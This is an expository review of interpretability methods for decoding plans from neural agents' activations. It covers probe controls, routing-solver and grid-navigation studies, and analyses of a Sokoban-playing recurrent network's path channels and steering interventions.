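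They give two possible explanations for these moderate gains. The activations may contain plans, or they may only describe the current board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. They leave deciding between these to future work on what the activations represent. The second explanation fits both agents equally well. The first fits IMPALA only if IMPALA plans, which is possible because it was labelled a non-planning agent based on its behaviour and training method, not on an analysis of its activations.

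The researchers also coloured a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Adding the activations of DRC or IMPALA did not improve the predictions. The researchers suggest these agents ignore the blue square because it does not affect reward. But the predictor also received the board, which shows the square, so a decodable route should have helped even if the agent ignored the colour. This counts slightly against the first explanation, though the predictor may have had too few examples to learn to combine the route with the board.

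High predictability is a poor sign of planning. The agent in the corridor is perfectly predictable. MuZero's actions are harder to predict, even from its own plan, partly because it searches again at every step and may change its plan. In another experiment, the researchers trained a world model separate from DRC and IMPALA and ran each agent's policy in it for five steps. Predictors given these simulated steps were more accurate than the predictor given MuZero's plan. Neither agent used the world model to choose its actions, so we can't tell from this accuracy whether they planned.

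### Whose future the probe predicts

The choice of labels also affects what a successful probe can show. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) studied networks that solve the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every point once and returns to the start. The networks build a tour one point at a time. Two, AM and POMO, learned by reinforcement learning, while a third, LEHD, learned from solved examples.

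For each unvisited point i, the probe computes a score, W · r_i + b, from the activations r_i associated with that point. It predicts the point with the highest score. The correct label is the point that the same network will choose h steps later if it continues the tour by itself, whether or not that choice is good.

Labels from the shortest tour would mix up two questions: whether the activations contain enough information about the map to work out a good route, and whether the network will take that route. A network might preserve the distances between points so well that a probe can find the best next point, even if the network never chooses it. If the network were heading along a poor route, a correct reading of its plan would be scored as an error. Askari and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier probe of routing networks, which only had to distinguish the optimal next connection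 from the connection to the nearest point.

Using the network's own choices as labels avoids this confusion, but the probe in the corridor also predicted the agent's own future. Changing the labels may also make little difference when a network performs well. On maps of 100 uniformly scattered points, LEHD's tours were on average 0.57% longer than the reference solutions, so its choices probably match the reference labels most of the time, and its mistakes would be the most informative cases.

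For LEHD, the probe predicted the following percentages of later choices correctly from the fifth of six decoder layers:

| Steps ahead | 100 points, all cases | 100 points, next choice not the nearest | 500 points, all cases | 500 points, next choice not the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 78.2 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 56.2 |
| 3 | 58.1 | 39.4 | 43.6 | 30.3 |
| 4 | 32.9 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
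| 5 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 17.4 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 15.4 | 13.7 |

Accuracy at one step ahead means little, because the network is about to compute that choice from much the same activations. Accuracy at two steps is impressive with so many candidates, but by five steps it is about the same as picking at random among the five most likely points. Probes on AM and POMO were also nearly perfect at one step, but their accuracy then fell sharply.

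A network that always went to the nearest unvisited point would be easy to predict, and the columns for "next choice not the nearest" are meant to rule this out. But they restrict only the next choice, and the probe predicts a later one. A network that skips the nearest point may well visit it soon afterwards, so the skipped point could be a decent guess for the choice two steps ahead. A probe given only the distances would show how much this matters. The weak results for AM and POMO are somewhat reassuring, since both models solve the same kinds of maps.

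Askari and colleagues then tested whether LEHD uses the information. At a step where LEHD ranked point a first and point a′ second, they worked out the route it would take after a′. They added the probe's direction to the activations for the second to fifth points on that route, but not to those for a or a′. This shifted LEHD's output towards a′. Changes in random directions, or to points much further along the route, did not change its decision.

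In another experiment, they edited the map instead of the activations, moving the later points on the alternative route closer together. LEHD's preference shifted towards a′ before it had taken the step, and POMO's shifted much less. This is fairly close to the blocked-branch test, because the immediate options stay in place and only what follows them changes.

Moving the same points further apart, however, had no meaningful effect on LEHD. This is odd if LEHD compares the lengths of the two routes, because making the alternative longer should make LEHD less likely to choose it. Perhaps LEHD would have visited the displaced points in a different order, limiting the extra distance. These experiments are good evidence that LEHD looks ahead but weaker evidence that it compares routes.

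### A world model the agent may never consult

The proof by Richens and colleagues that capable agents contain a world model takes a different approach. It concerns environments with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent observes the state and receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. An algorithm can then compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, and its error satisfies

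|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The algorithm gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. Suppose a push opens a sticky door with unknown probability P. The agent can aim for the door to open more than k times in n pushes, or at most k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. As k rises from 0, the agent switches from the first aim to the second, and k/n at the switch is roughly P. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001.

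The guarantee depends on the variety and length of the goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can recover anything about P from an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its actions. Nor does the theorem cover the agent in the corridor, which does the same thing whatever its goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the algorithm recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The original proof assumes the agent observes the full state and does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these assumptions and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

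None of this shows that an agent uses the model when it acts. One could run a perfect planner on every goal and situation in a small environment and store its choices in a table. A second agent that looks up each action in the table would make the same choices as the planner, so the algorithm would recover the same world model from both, but the second agent predicts nothing when it acts. Its world model is spread across the entries for many goals, and each decision uses only one entry.

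Such a table would arguably be impossibly large in any interesting environment. A network that handles goals it never saw in training has to compute its choices somehow, and using a model would be a natural way to do so. This makes it more plausible that capable agents use a model, but training could also compress the results of good planning into shortcuts that involve no prediction when the agent acts. An agent can also have a good model but plan badly with it. Richens and colleagues point out that such an agent could fail the theorem's competence condition, so their algorithm might miss a model that a probe would find.

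Intervening on a predicted consequence could show whether an agent consults its model. The theorem doesn't help us intervene, because the algorithm uses only the agent's choices. It can't show where in the activations the model is, or whether it is in any one place.

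## Controls for content supplied by the probe

A probe may learn enough from its training examples to produce a plan that the agent never formed. Suppose a probe is trained to read an agent's route through a maze from its activations. If the same mazes appear in training and testing, the probe can memorise the route for each maze. Even if the test mazes are new, it may work out a route itself from a map of the maze in the activations. And if it outputs the route one step at a time, it can use what it has learned about typical routes to make the steps fit together. The adversarial decoder for the Game of Life carried a similar risk, since its training rewarded boards that looked real.

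### Information and accessibility

It is natural to ask how much information the activations contain about the agent's future. For a feedforward agent, which computes its activations from the current observation alone, they can't contain more than the observation does. Let X be the observation, G the activations and Y the agent's future route. The *mutual information* I(G; Y) is the amount by which knowing G reduces uncertainty about Y. Because G is a function of X, the data-processing inequality gives

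I(G; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing an input can lose information but never add any. For a recurrent agent, the input is the whole history of observations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use this principle, the data processing inequality, to prove that a language model's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, provided that different sentences produce different activations.

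If the agent and the maze both follow fixed rules, the observation completely determines the route. A probe of unlimited power could then contain a copy of the agent and of the maze's rules, run them on the raw observation, and output the route without error.

What activations can do is make information easier to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate this with an encrypted document. It has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text does, but only the plain text is of much use to a reader without the key. They therefore measure *V-information*, the information that a limited family V of probes can extract. The uncertainty that remains after seeing G is

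H_V(Y | G) = the lowest average of −log p(Y) that any probe in V achieves from G,

where p(Y) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The V-information is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | G), where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty of the best probe that sees nothing.

For example, suppose an agent turns left at a fork half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its turn. Suppose also that no linear probe on the raw map can do better than guessing, while one on the activations always gives the correct turn a probability of 0.9. The mutual information is 1 bit for both the map and the activations, but the V-information is 0 bits for the map and 1 + log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.85 bits for the activations. The V-information differs because the network has done some computation that a linear probe could not do.

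Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the mutual information. They see no difference between a probe that learns a task and activations that encode it. This is right for measuring how much information the activations contain, but it matters a great deal whether the agent or the probe worked out the route when the question is whether the agent plans.

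Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments suggest that even large probes measure how accessible information is in practice. They used deep networks as probes to compare the activations of the language model BERT with simple word vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information about parts of speech than these vectors do. Yet BERT did better in only five of eleven languages, because probes with limited training data don't extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters and call for a rigorous definition of it.

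### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of the language model ELMo. In the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags follow no rule, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

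A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could learn almost any arbitrary set of tags, so its extra 0.1 points on the real tags are little evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

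To use this test on an agent, a researcher needs something that recurs, as words do. Suppose an agent visits the same 400 mazes many times from different starting squares, and a probe predicts its turn at the fork. In the control task, each maze gets a random turn. The researcher tests the probes on new visits to the same mazes and gets these invented accuracies:

| Probe | Real turns (%) | Random turns (%) | Selectivity |
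|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| Larger network | 93 | 90 | 3 |
| Network that searches for paths | 96 | 52 | 44 |

The larger network may have memorised the 400 turns, so its 93% is hard to interpret. Memorising cannot easily explain the linear probe's 90%, because that probe could memorise few of the random turns.

The path-searching network has the highest selectivity, even though it finds every route itself from the map in the activations. It does badly on the control task because searching for paths doesn't help it predict random turns. The test can therefore detect a probe that memorises answers but not one that computes them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property the probe predicts. This is too strong for a route through a maze, because the activations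 may encode only the map.

Low selectivity is also ambiguous. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal probe for a control task memorises, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise poorly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether a score on random labels reflects the probe alone.

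A probe's selectivity probably depends on the layer it reads, since activations that identify each word clearly make memorising easier. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer gives easier access to the identity of the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative to accuracy and selectivity. As Hewitt and colleagues describe it, the method counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe that helps predict them. This count should include the weights that a path-searching probe needs for its search, which the control task ignores. But a compact search procedure would add few bits, so other comparisons are still needed.

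### Controls for a probe that solves the maze

The most direct comparison is the *input baseline*, the same kind of probe trained on the raw observation. If it does equally well, the network has not made the route any more accessible to that probe. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a probe that predicts the optimal move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line. The board alone determines that move, so the figure is hard to judge unless we know how well a similar probe does without the trained network.

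Bush and colleagues ran an input baseline on their Sokoban agent. For each square, their probes predict either the direction from which the agent will next enter it or the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a fifth label. One version reads the activations at that square alone and has 160 parameters, while another reads the 3 × 3 patch around it and has 1,440. Because "never" is the correct label for most squares, a probe that always gave that answer could be highly accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore use macro F1, which averages the separate scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

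The probes on activations did far better than those on the observation. Widening the window considerably improved the observation probes but hardly helped the activation probes. If the activation probes had been computing directions from the surrounding squares, the wider window should have helped them too. This suggests that the network had already brought the relevant information to each square.

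However, this baseline is fairly weak. The observation has seven numbers per square, so the narrow probe receives only what that square contains, such as a wall or a box. The agent's layers pass information between neighbouring squares, so the activations at one square can reflect much of the board. If a probe on the activations beats the baseline, the network has gathered useful information from other squares, but that information might be a feature of the map, such as a clear path to a target, rather than a planned push. A probe that receives the whole board would be a stronger baseline, though it would need more parameters.

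Subtracting the baseline's score can also hide a real contribution. Suppose the observation settles 80% of turns because a wall blocks one entrance, and the activations encode only the turns in the remaining 20%. A probe on the activations would then do worse than the baseline, even though the activations contain exactly the hard cases. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by training one probe on the observation together with the activations and another on the observation with zeros in their place:

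contribution = Perf([X; G]) − Perf([X; 0]).

They applied this to ELMo, using word vectors that ignore context as the baseline. With simple subtraction, the second layer seemed to have less information about parts of speech than the first (0.16 bits against 0.20). With their method, the second layer had 0.20 bits and the first had 0.22, so much of the apparent loss was of information that the word itself already supplied.

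An untrained copy of the agent, with random weights, helps address the weakness in the Sokoban baseline. It passes information between squares in the same way as the trained agent, so if a probe does better on the trained agent, the improvement must come from training. Hewitt and Liang recommend random networks as a complement to control tasks. But training might have improved only the agent's encoding of walls and boxes, which could make it easier for the probe to find routes itself.

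To test whether the probe is working out routes itself from a map in the agent's activity, a researcher could train the same architecture on the same mazes to reproduce the layout or count dead ends, neither of which requires choosing a route. If the probe reads routes equally well from this network, a good map is enough for the probe to succeed, and its success is no reason to credit the agent with a plan. If the probe does better on the agent, training to act made the difference. The agent may still have learned features that help it act without evaluating routes, such as which corridors are usually dead ends.

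Limiting the probe is a more general safeguard. A linear probe given only one square cannot trace a path across the board, so the search must have happened outside the probe. It can still do simple arithmetic, as the corridor agent's probe did when it added 5 to the current position. A linear probe also misses anything the network encodes in a more complicated form.

Testing on new mazes prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising old ones. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 from a separate set of levels. All the steps of an episode should be on the same side of the split, since neighbouring steps have very similar activations. A probe that searches for paths can still succeed on new mazes, because a search procedure works on any maze. A control task with one random label per maze is useless as a test of memory on new mazes, since no probe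 can predict the random label of a maze outside its training set better than chance.

Probes can also exploit regularities in where or when a label occurs. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They copied hidden states from a language model's written reasoning, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and used a probe to predict whether each state would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating a state's position in the reasoning.

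The researchers used two controls. The first gives all states at the same position in the reasoning the same random label, which tests whether the probe can recognise positions. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks the link between a label and its state. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, where guessing would score 0.5.

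| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

These are averages over 25 tasks, with every test question kept out of training. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone can't explain their success. But some questions may be easier than others, and shuffling also breaks the link between labels and questions. A probe that detected easy questions would also do better on the real labels.

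For an agent in a maze, a researcher could shuffle each square's labels across episodes. If the agent nearly always enters a doorway from the left, a probe that has learned this pattern will score equally well on the shuffled labels. A better score on the real labels shows that the probe uses information specific to the episode, but not whether that information is a plan or a map from which the probe computes the route.

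### Decoding a whole plan at once

These problems are more serious when a decoder outputs a sequence of actions and uses each action to help predict the next. Suppose the activations narrow a route down to two equally likely options, "up, up, right" and "right, right, up". A step-by-step decoder might choose "up" first, then use what it learned from other routes to add "up" and "right". Its output is coherent because the later actions follow from its own first choice, and the whole route will be correct half the time. A decoder that predicts each step separately could output "up, right, right", which matches neither route and reveals the uncertainty.

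*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore decodes whole plans all at once. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that writes out some reasoning before each move. It receives a text map of a grid between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares and has to get around walls to reach a goal. It chooses an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest.

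The researchers first tested whether the activations contain the map. They gave a probe the activations and the coordinates of a square and trained it to predict what the square contains. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network reached 75.7% accuracy and a linear probe reached 39.1%. Even on the largest grids, the network's top predictions for the agent's and goal's locations were on average less than two squares off. A nonlinear decoder can therefore extract from the activations much of the information it needs to work out a sensible direction itself.

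Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's moves with the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real map. They conclude that many errors came from a mistaken internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But two of the four moves are often optimal in an open grid, so many bad moves would be optimal on a wrong map by chance. The probe also seems to have made mistakes. Depending on grid size, between 61.1% and 86.6% of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal on the real one. In those cases, the agent probably had better information than the probe recovered.

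The plan decoder receives the activations of three tokens from one layer, either just before the agent starts reasoning or just before it outputs its first move. The decoder is a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, with ten slots, one for each of the next ten moves. Each slot receives the same activations but not the moves predicted by the other slots. The researchers trained versions with one, two and four layers on 3,000 trajectories and tested them on 300. They counted a prediction of N moves as correct only if all N matched the moves the agent then made.

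The one-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly 45.5% of the time before reasoning and 50.6% after it, but its accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences. The two-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it. It was more accurate after reasoning for sequences of up to four moves, but more accurate before reasoning for longer ones. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, the first six in 5.0% and the first seven in 3.8%. The four-layer decoder got some longer sequences right but did not consistently improve on the smaller decoders.

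Arghal and colleagues compare these results with random guessing among four moves, which would get N moves right with probability 0.25^N, or about 0.1% for five moves. They also argue that if the decoder were solving the navigation task itself, larger decoders should have done consistently better. They suggest that reasoning shifts what the activations encode from the wider layout and longer plans towards the next move.

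Random guessing is too easy a baseline because agents tend to keep moving in the same direction and rarely turn back. If 65% of moves repeated the previous one (an invented figure), a decoder that read only the first move and repeated it would get five moves right about 0.415 × 0.65⁴ = 7.4% of the time. One-shot decoding doesn't prevent this, because every slot can read the first move from the same activations and output a likely continuation. The average path was also only 4.93 moves long, so many of the ten-move targets must extend past the end of the path, and how the researchers score those positions could matter a lot. The results for long sequences also rest on few cases, since 3.8% of 300 is about 11.

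Decoder size is also a weak control here. The decoder's initial projection alone has nearly three million weights, and a four-layer version might well overfit 3,000 trajectories even if it were learning to navigate. The two-layer decoder does better than the one-layer version on longer sequences, but this could be because the plan is hard to read or because the larger decoder can do more computation of its own. Training the same decoder on the grid itself, the decoded map, or the activations of an untrained model would be more informative.

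The change in first-move accuracy is better evidence. After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75% to 60%, while first-move predictions became more accurate. If the decoder were working out the move from the map, its predictions should have become less accurate too. The activations just before the output therefore probably contain the chosen move more directly. But by then the model has finished reasoning in text, so the decoder may be reading a stored decision rather than a plan in progress.

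Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the agent's move by patching in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was on a different square. The move never changed in 456 runs that patched a single layer. It changed only when they patched all layers at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Patching the grid tokens in every layer comes close to giving the model a different grid, so that result provides little evidence about a decoded plan. They conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers and leave its causal role unresolved.

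### Failing to decode what is there

Just before the model output its first move, the two-layer decoder predicted that move correctly 66.5% of the time, so the decoder must have missed some of what determined the choice. Researchers who guard only against detecting false plans may fail to detect plans that are real.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, shows how far the results of decoding and intervention can differ. He studied six language models on 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. For each task, he computed a *function vector* by averaging the activations over prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average over prompts without them. He then added this vector to the activations in a prompt without examples to test whether the model would do the task. Separately, he applied the logit lens to prompts with neither examples nor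 added vectors. He counted an answer as decodable if it was among the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases at the best layer, and he counted steering as successful if the model answered correctly more than 10% of the time.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not decodable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected the answer to be decodable in most cases where steering failed, but only three of the 72 combinations of task and model had both failed steering and a decodable answer. In ten combinations, steering worked even though the answer wasn't decodable. For example, adding the vector for capitals to one version of LLaMA produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens found it in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. Adjusting the lens to each layer's format closed only one of 14 such gaps. The count of 14 comes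 from another part of the paper and doesn't match the ten in the table.

He then trained a neural network with one hidden layer as a probe, along with a control probe on shuffled labels. The main probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. The clearest case was the first-letter task on a version of Gemma, where the right answer was in the logit lens's top ten 8.1% of the time and in the probe's top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control probe. The model's activity contained the information in a form that the logit lens could not decode.

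No decoder passed the test in the other five cases, but there may have been no answer to find. Nadaf decoded activations before adding the vector, so the model may not yet have been computing one. The vector worked best in early layers, and he interprets it as an instruction that later layers carry out rather than as the answer itself. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that an answer was already present.

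The control probe also exposed six false positives, one in each model, all on the task of naming an object's colour. The real probes had the right colour in their top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the control probes did so 88% to 99% of the time. There are few common colours, so a probe can list the ten most frequent and usually include the right one without using the activations. Nadaf tested both kinds of probe on words they had not seen in training, where memorising random labels does not help, so his control detected the effect of label frequencies rather than memorisation. A researcher decoding moves would face the same problem if nearly every square had the label "never".

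### A protocol for testing a plan probe

A researcher who wants to decode plans from an agent could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the labels and the kind of probe before looking at the results, and start with a linear probe that sees only a small part of the activations. Take the labels from the agent's own later behaviour.
2. Test on new mazes, keep each episode on one side of the split, and use a score that gives no credit for always choosing the commonest label.
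3. Train the same kind of probe on the raw observation, including a version that sees the whole board. Then measure what the activations add when the probe has both.
4. Repeat the probing on an untrained copy of the agent and on a network trained to reproduce the map. If routes are as easy to read there, the agent's activations are not evidence of a plan.
5. Check memory with random labels on mazes that recur, and check habits by shuffling the real labels for each square among episodes.
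6. Decode all the steps of a plan at once, and compare the result with a decoder that receives only the observation and the agent's next move.
7. If the probe fails, try a larger one with the same controls before concluding that the activations contain no plan.

If a probe passes these tests, some information about the agent's future is easier to decode from the activations than from the observation. The agent may not use that information, however. Some directions found by probes predict behaviour well but have no effect when a researcher adds them to the activations.

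## Altering and dissecting the plans of a Sokoban agent

Researchers have probably tested decoded plans most thoroughly in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They have read routes from its activations, changed those routes to see whether its behaviour changes to match, and examined its weights to trace how some of the routes form.

### The game and the network

A Sokoban player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. It can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there. The usual levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area. The agent earns one point for putting a box on a target and ten for finishing the level, so a greedy push can gain one point but make the ten impossible to earn.

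The agent is the DRC, or Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Most of the later work examines a version with three recurrent layers, which run in sequence three times before each move. One run through the three layers is a *tick*. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a *channel* is one of these numbers taken across all the squares. A layer updates each square from the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small grids of weights, or *kernels*, everywhere. Information therefore spreads about one square per update, although each layer also receives a summary of the whole board. No component predicts the next board or searches through moves.

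After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 96% for a large feedforward network. Early evidence that the DRC plans came from giving it more time. Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, which let the network run extra ticks on an unchanged board. The DRC then solved about 5% more of these levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

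The agent also gains time on its own by walking in circles. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and found that it often circles near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Making it stand still for the first six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The extra time evidently mattered more than the walking, though it could help a network for reasons other than planning.

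### Reading routes with a linear probe

To look for the plan, Bush and colleagues used the linear probes that had outperformed their input baseline, one for the agent's steps and one for the boxes' movements. They mostly used the smaller version, in which each probe has 160 parameters, one weight for every pairing of the 32 numbers at a square with the five labels (four directions and "never").

When the researchers draw the predicted labels as arrows on the board, the arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The probe can't be connecting the arrows itself, because it reads one square at a time. The routes contain mistakes, more often in the agent's movement than in the boxes', but these nearly always disappear over the next few moves.

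To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and applied the probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour improved over these ticks, for both concepts and at all three layers. Since the probes stayed fixed, the improvement came from changes in the network's activity.

In individual levels, several routes seem to grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which saves effort because two short searches can meet in the middle. Routes form even when the researchers remove the agent from the board, leaving nothing to push the boxes, although some of these routes later vanish for unknown reasons. These are all selected examples on handmade levels, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does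 it.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues then built two sets of 200 levels, in which the agent can reach the same goal by a short or a long route. In one set, the routes lead the agent to the part of the board that holds the boxes. In the other, they are routes for pushing one of the boxes to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

At every step, the researchers add the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. They also add the vector for the appropriate direction to the activations at one square at the start of the long route, until the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They count the intervention as a success only if the agent takes the long route and still solves the level, so merely confusing the agent isn't enough. For comparison, they repeat the procedure with random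 vectors of similar length.

| Layer | Agent's path: probe vectors (%) | Agent's path: random vectors (%) | Box's route: probe vectors (%) | Box's route: random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors clearly have an effect that random ones usually don't. But the random vectors for the agent's path did surprisingly well on average. At layer 3 their average success rate was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across five sets of vectors. With that average, a spread this large means that at least one random set succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps some random vectors disrupt the short path so that only the long one remains. If so, part of the 98.8% might also come from disruption rather than from the meaning of "never". The result for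 boxes at layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

The researchers mark only the first square of the long route, so the network has to supply the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan after four steps runs along the long route. Adding a direction at one square seems to change what the network does with the others, which is further evidence of a real plan.

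### Why a similar intervention scored only 20.7%

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues also used linear probes to change the agent's planned movement, succeeding in at most 20.7% of cases. The two groups measured different things, so this low success rate does not show that replication failed.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | handmade, with a short and a long route | standard hard levels |
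| Where they intervene | along the short route and at the start of the long one | only at the agent's current square |
| What counts as success | the agent solves the level by the long route | the agent's action at that step changes to the chosen one |
| Best result for agent movement | 98.8% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to the activations h that would raise the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level α. If p is the probe's vector for that direction, the changed activations are

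h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖².

They also set the scores for the other labels to zero. A single attempt to change the agent's direction succeeded 7.1% of the time. The 20.7% figure comes from trying all three alternative directions at each step and counting a success if any of them worked. Three times 7.1 is 21.3, which is close to 20.7, so more than one direction must rarely have worked at the same step.

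It is hard to make an agent take an arbitrary step in the middle of a difficult level. The step may lead nowhere, and the neighbouring squares still encode the old plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this conflict may make the network malfunction. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, use levels where the long route always works, and they suppress the short route along its length.

The agent's own path also matters less when it is pushing a box, because the box's route then determines where the agent must go. Box probes did much better under the same one-step criterion, succeeding in 49.3% of single attempts and 82.5% of best cases. Bush and colleagues' agent-path levels mostly test how the agent walks to the boxes, which is when its own planned path should matter most. The two scores are therefore compatible, but 98.8% isn't the chance that a probe can redirect the agent at any moment.

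When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. So the decoded route influences the agent, but other information on the board can override it.

### Reading the plan directly from the channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network without trained probes. In *Interpreting learned search*, they inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and found that 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, represent movement. For example, a "push down" channel is strongly active at squares from which the agent will later push a box down. The other 37 either represent such things as the next action or the positions of targets, or have no clear meaning.

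Some path channels mostly represent moves in the next ten steps, and others mostly represent moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the agent plan two different moves through the same square, which a plan drawn with one arrow per square can't show. If one box has to cross a square going right and a second box has to cross it later going down, a short-term channel holds "right" while a long-term one holds "down". Once the first box has passed, "down" moves into a short-term channel.

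Together the channels predict movements up to 50 steps ahead. Given one square where a movement will happen and one where it won't, they rank the first higher more than 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a trained probe can give, because a trained probe might work out the route itself. The researchers still had to choose the labels by eye, and they used regression to find how far each channel is shifted relative to the board. As a check, they tried to predict each channel's activity from only the current positions of the agent, boxes, targets and floor. The correlation was below 0.2 for every channel. Adding future movements raised it to an average of 0.66 for the box-movement channels.

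Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the channels directly and measured success step by step, as in the 2024 experiment. Editing the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probes. Editing the agent-movement channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the agent-movement probes. So the low score for agent movement was partly due to a weak probe and partly due to how they counted success. They note that they did not exclude steps on which the agent was pushing a box.

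### How the network builds and prunes a route

The plan starts in the kernels that connect the observation to the path channels. For a box, these kernels activate nearby squares in the direction of a possible push. For a target, they activate the squares from which a box could be pushed onto it. For example, they activate the square to the left of a target in the "push right" channel.

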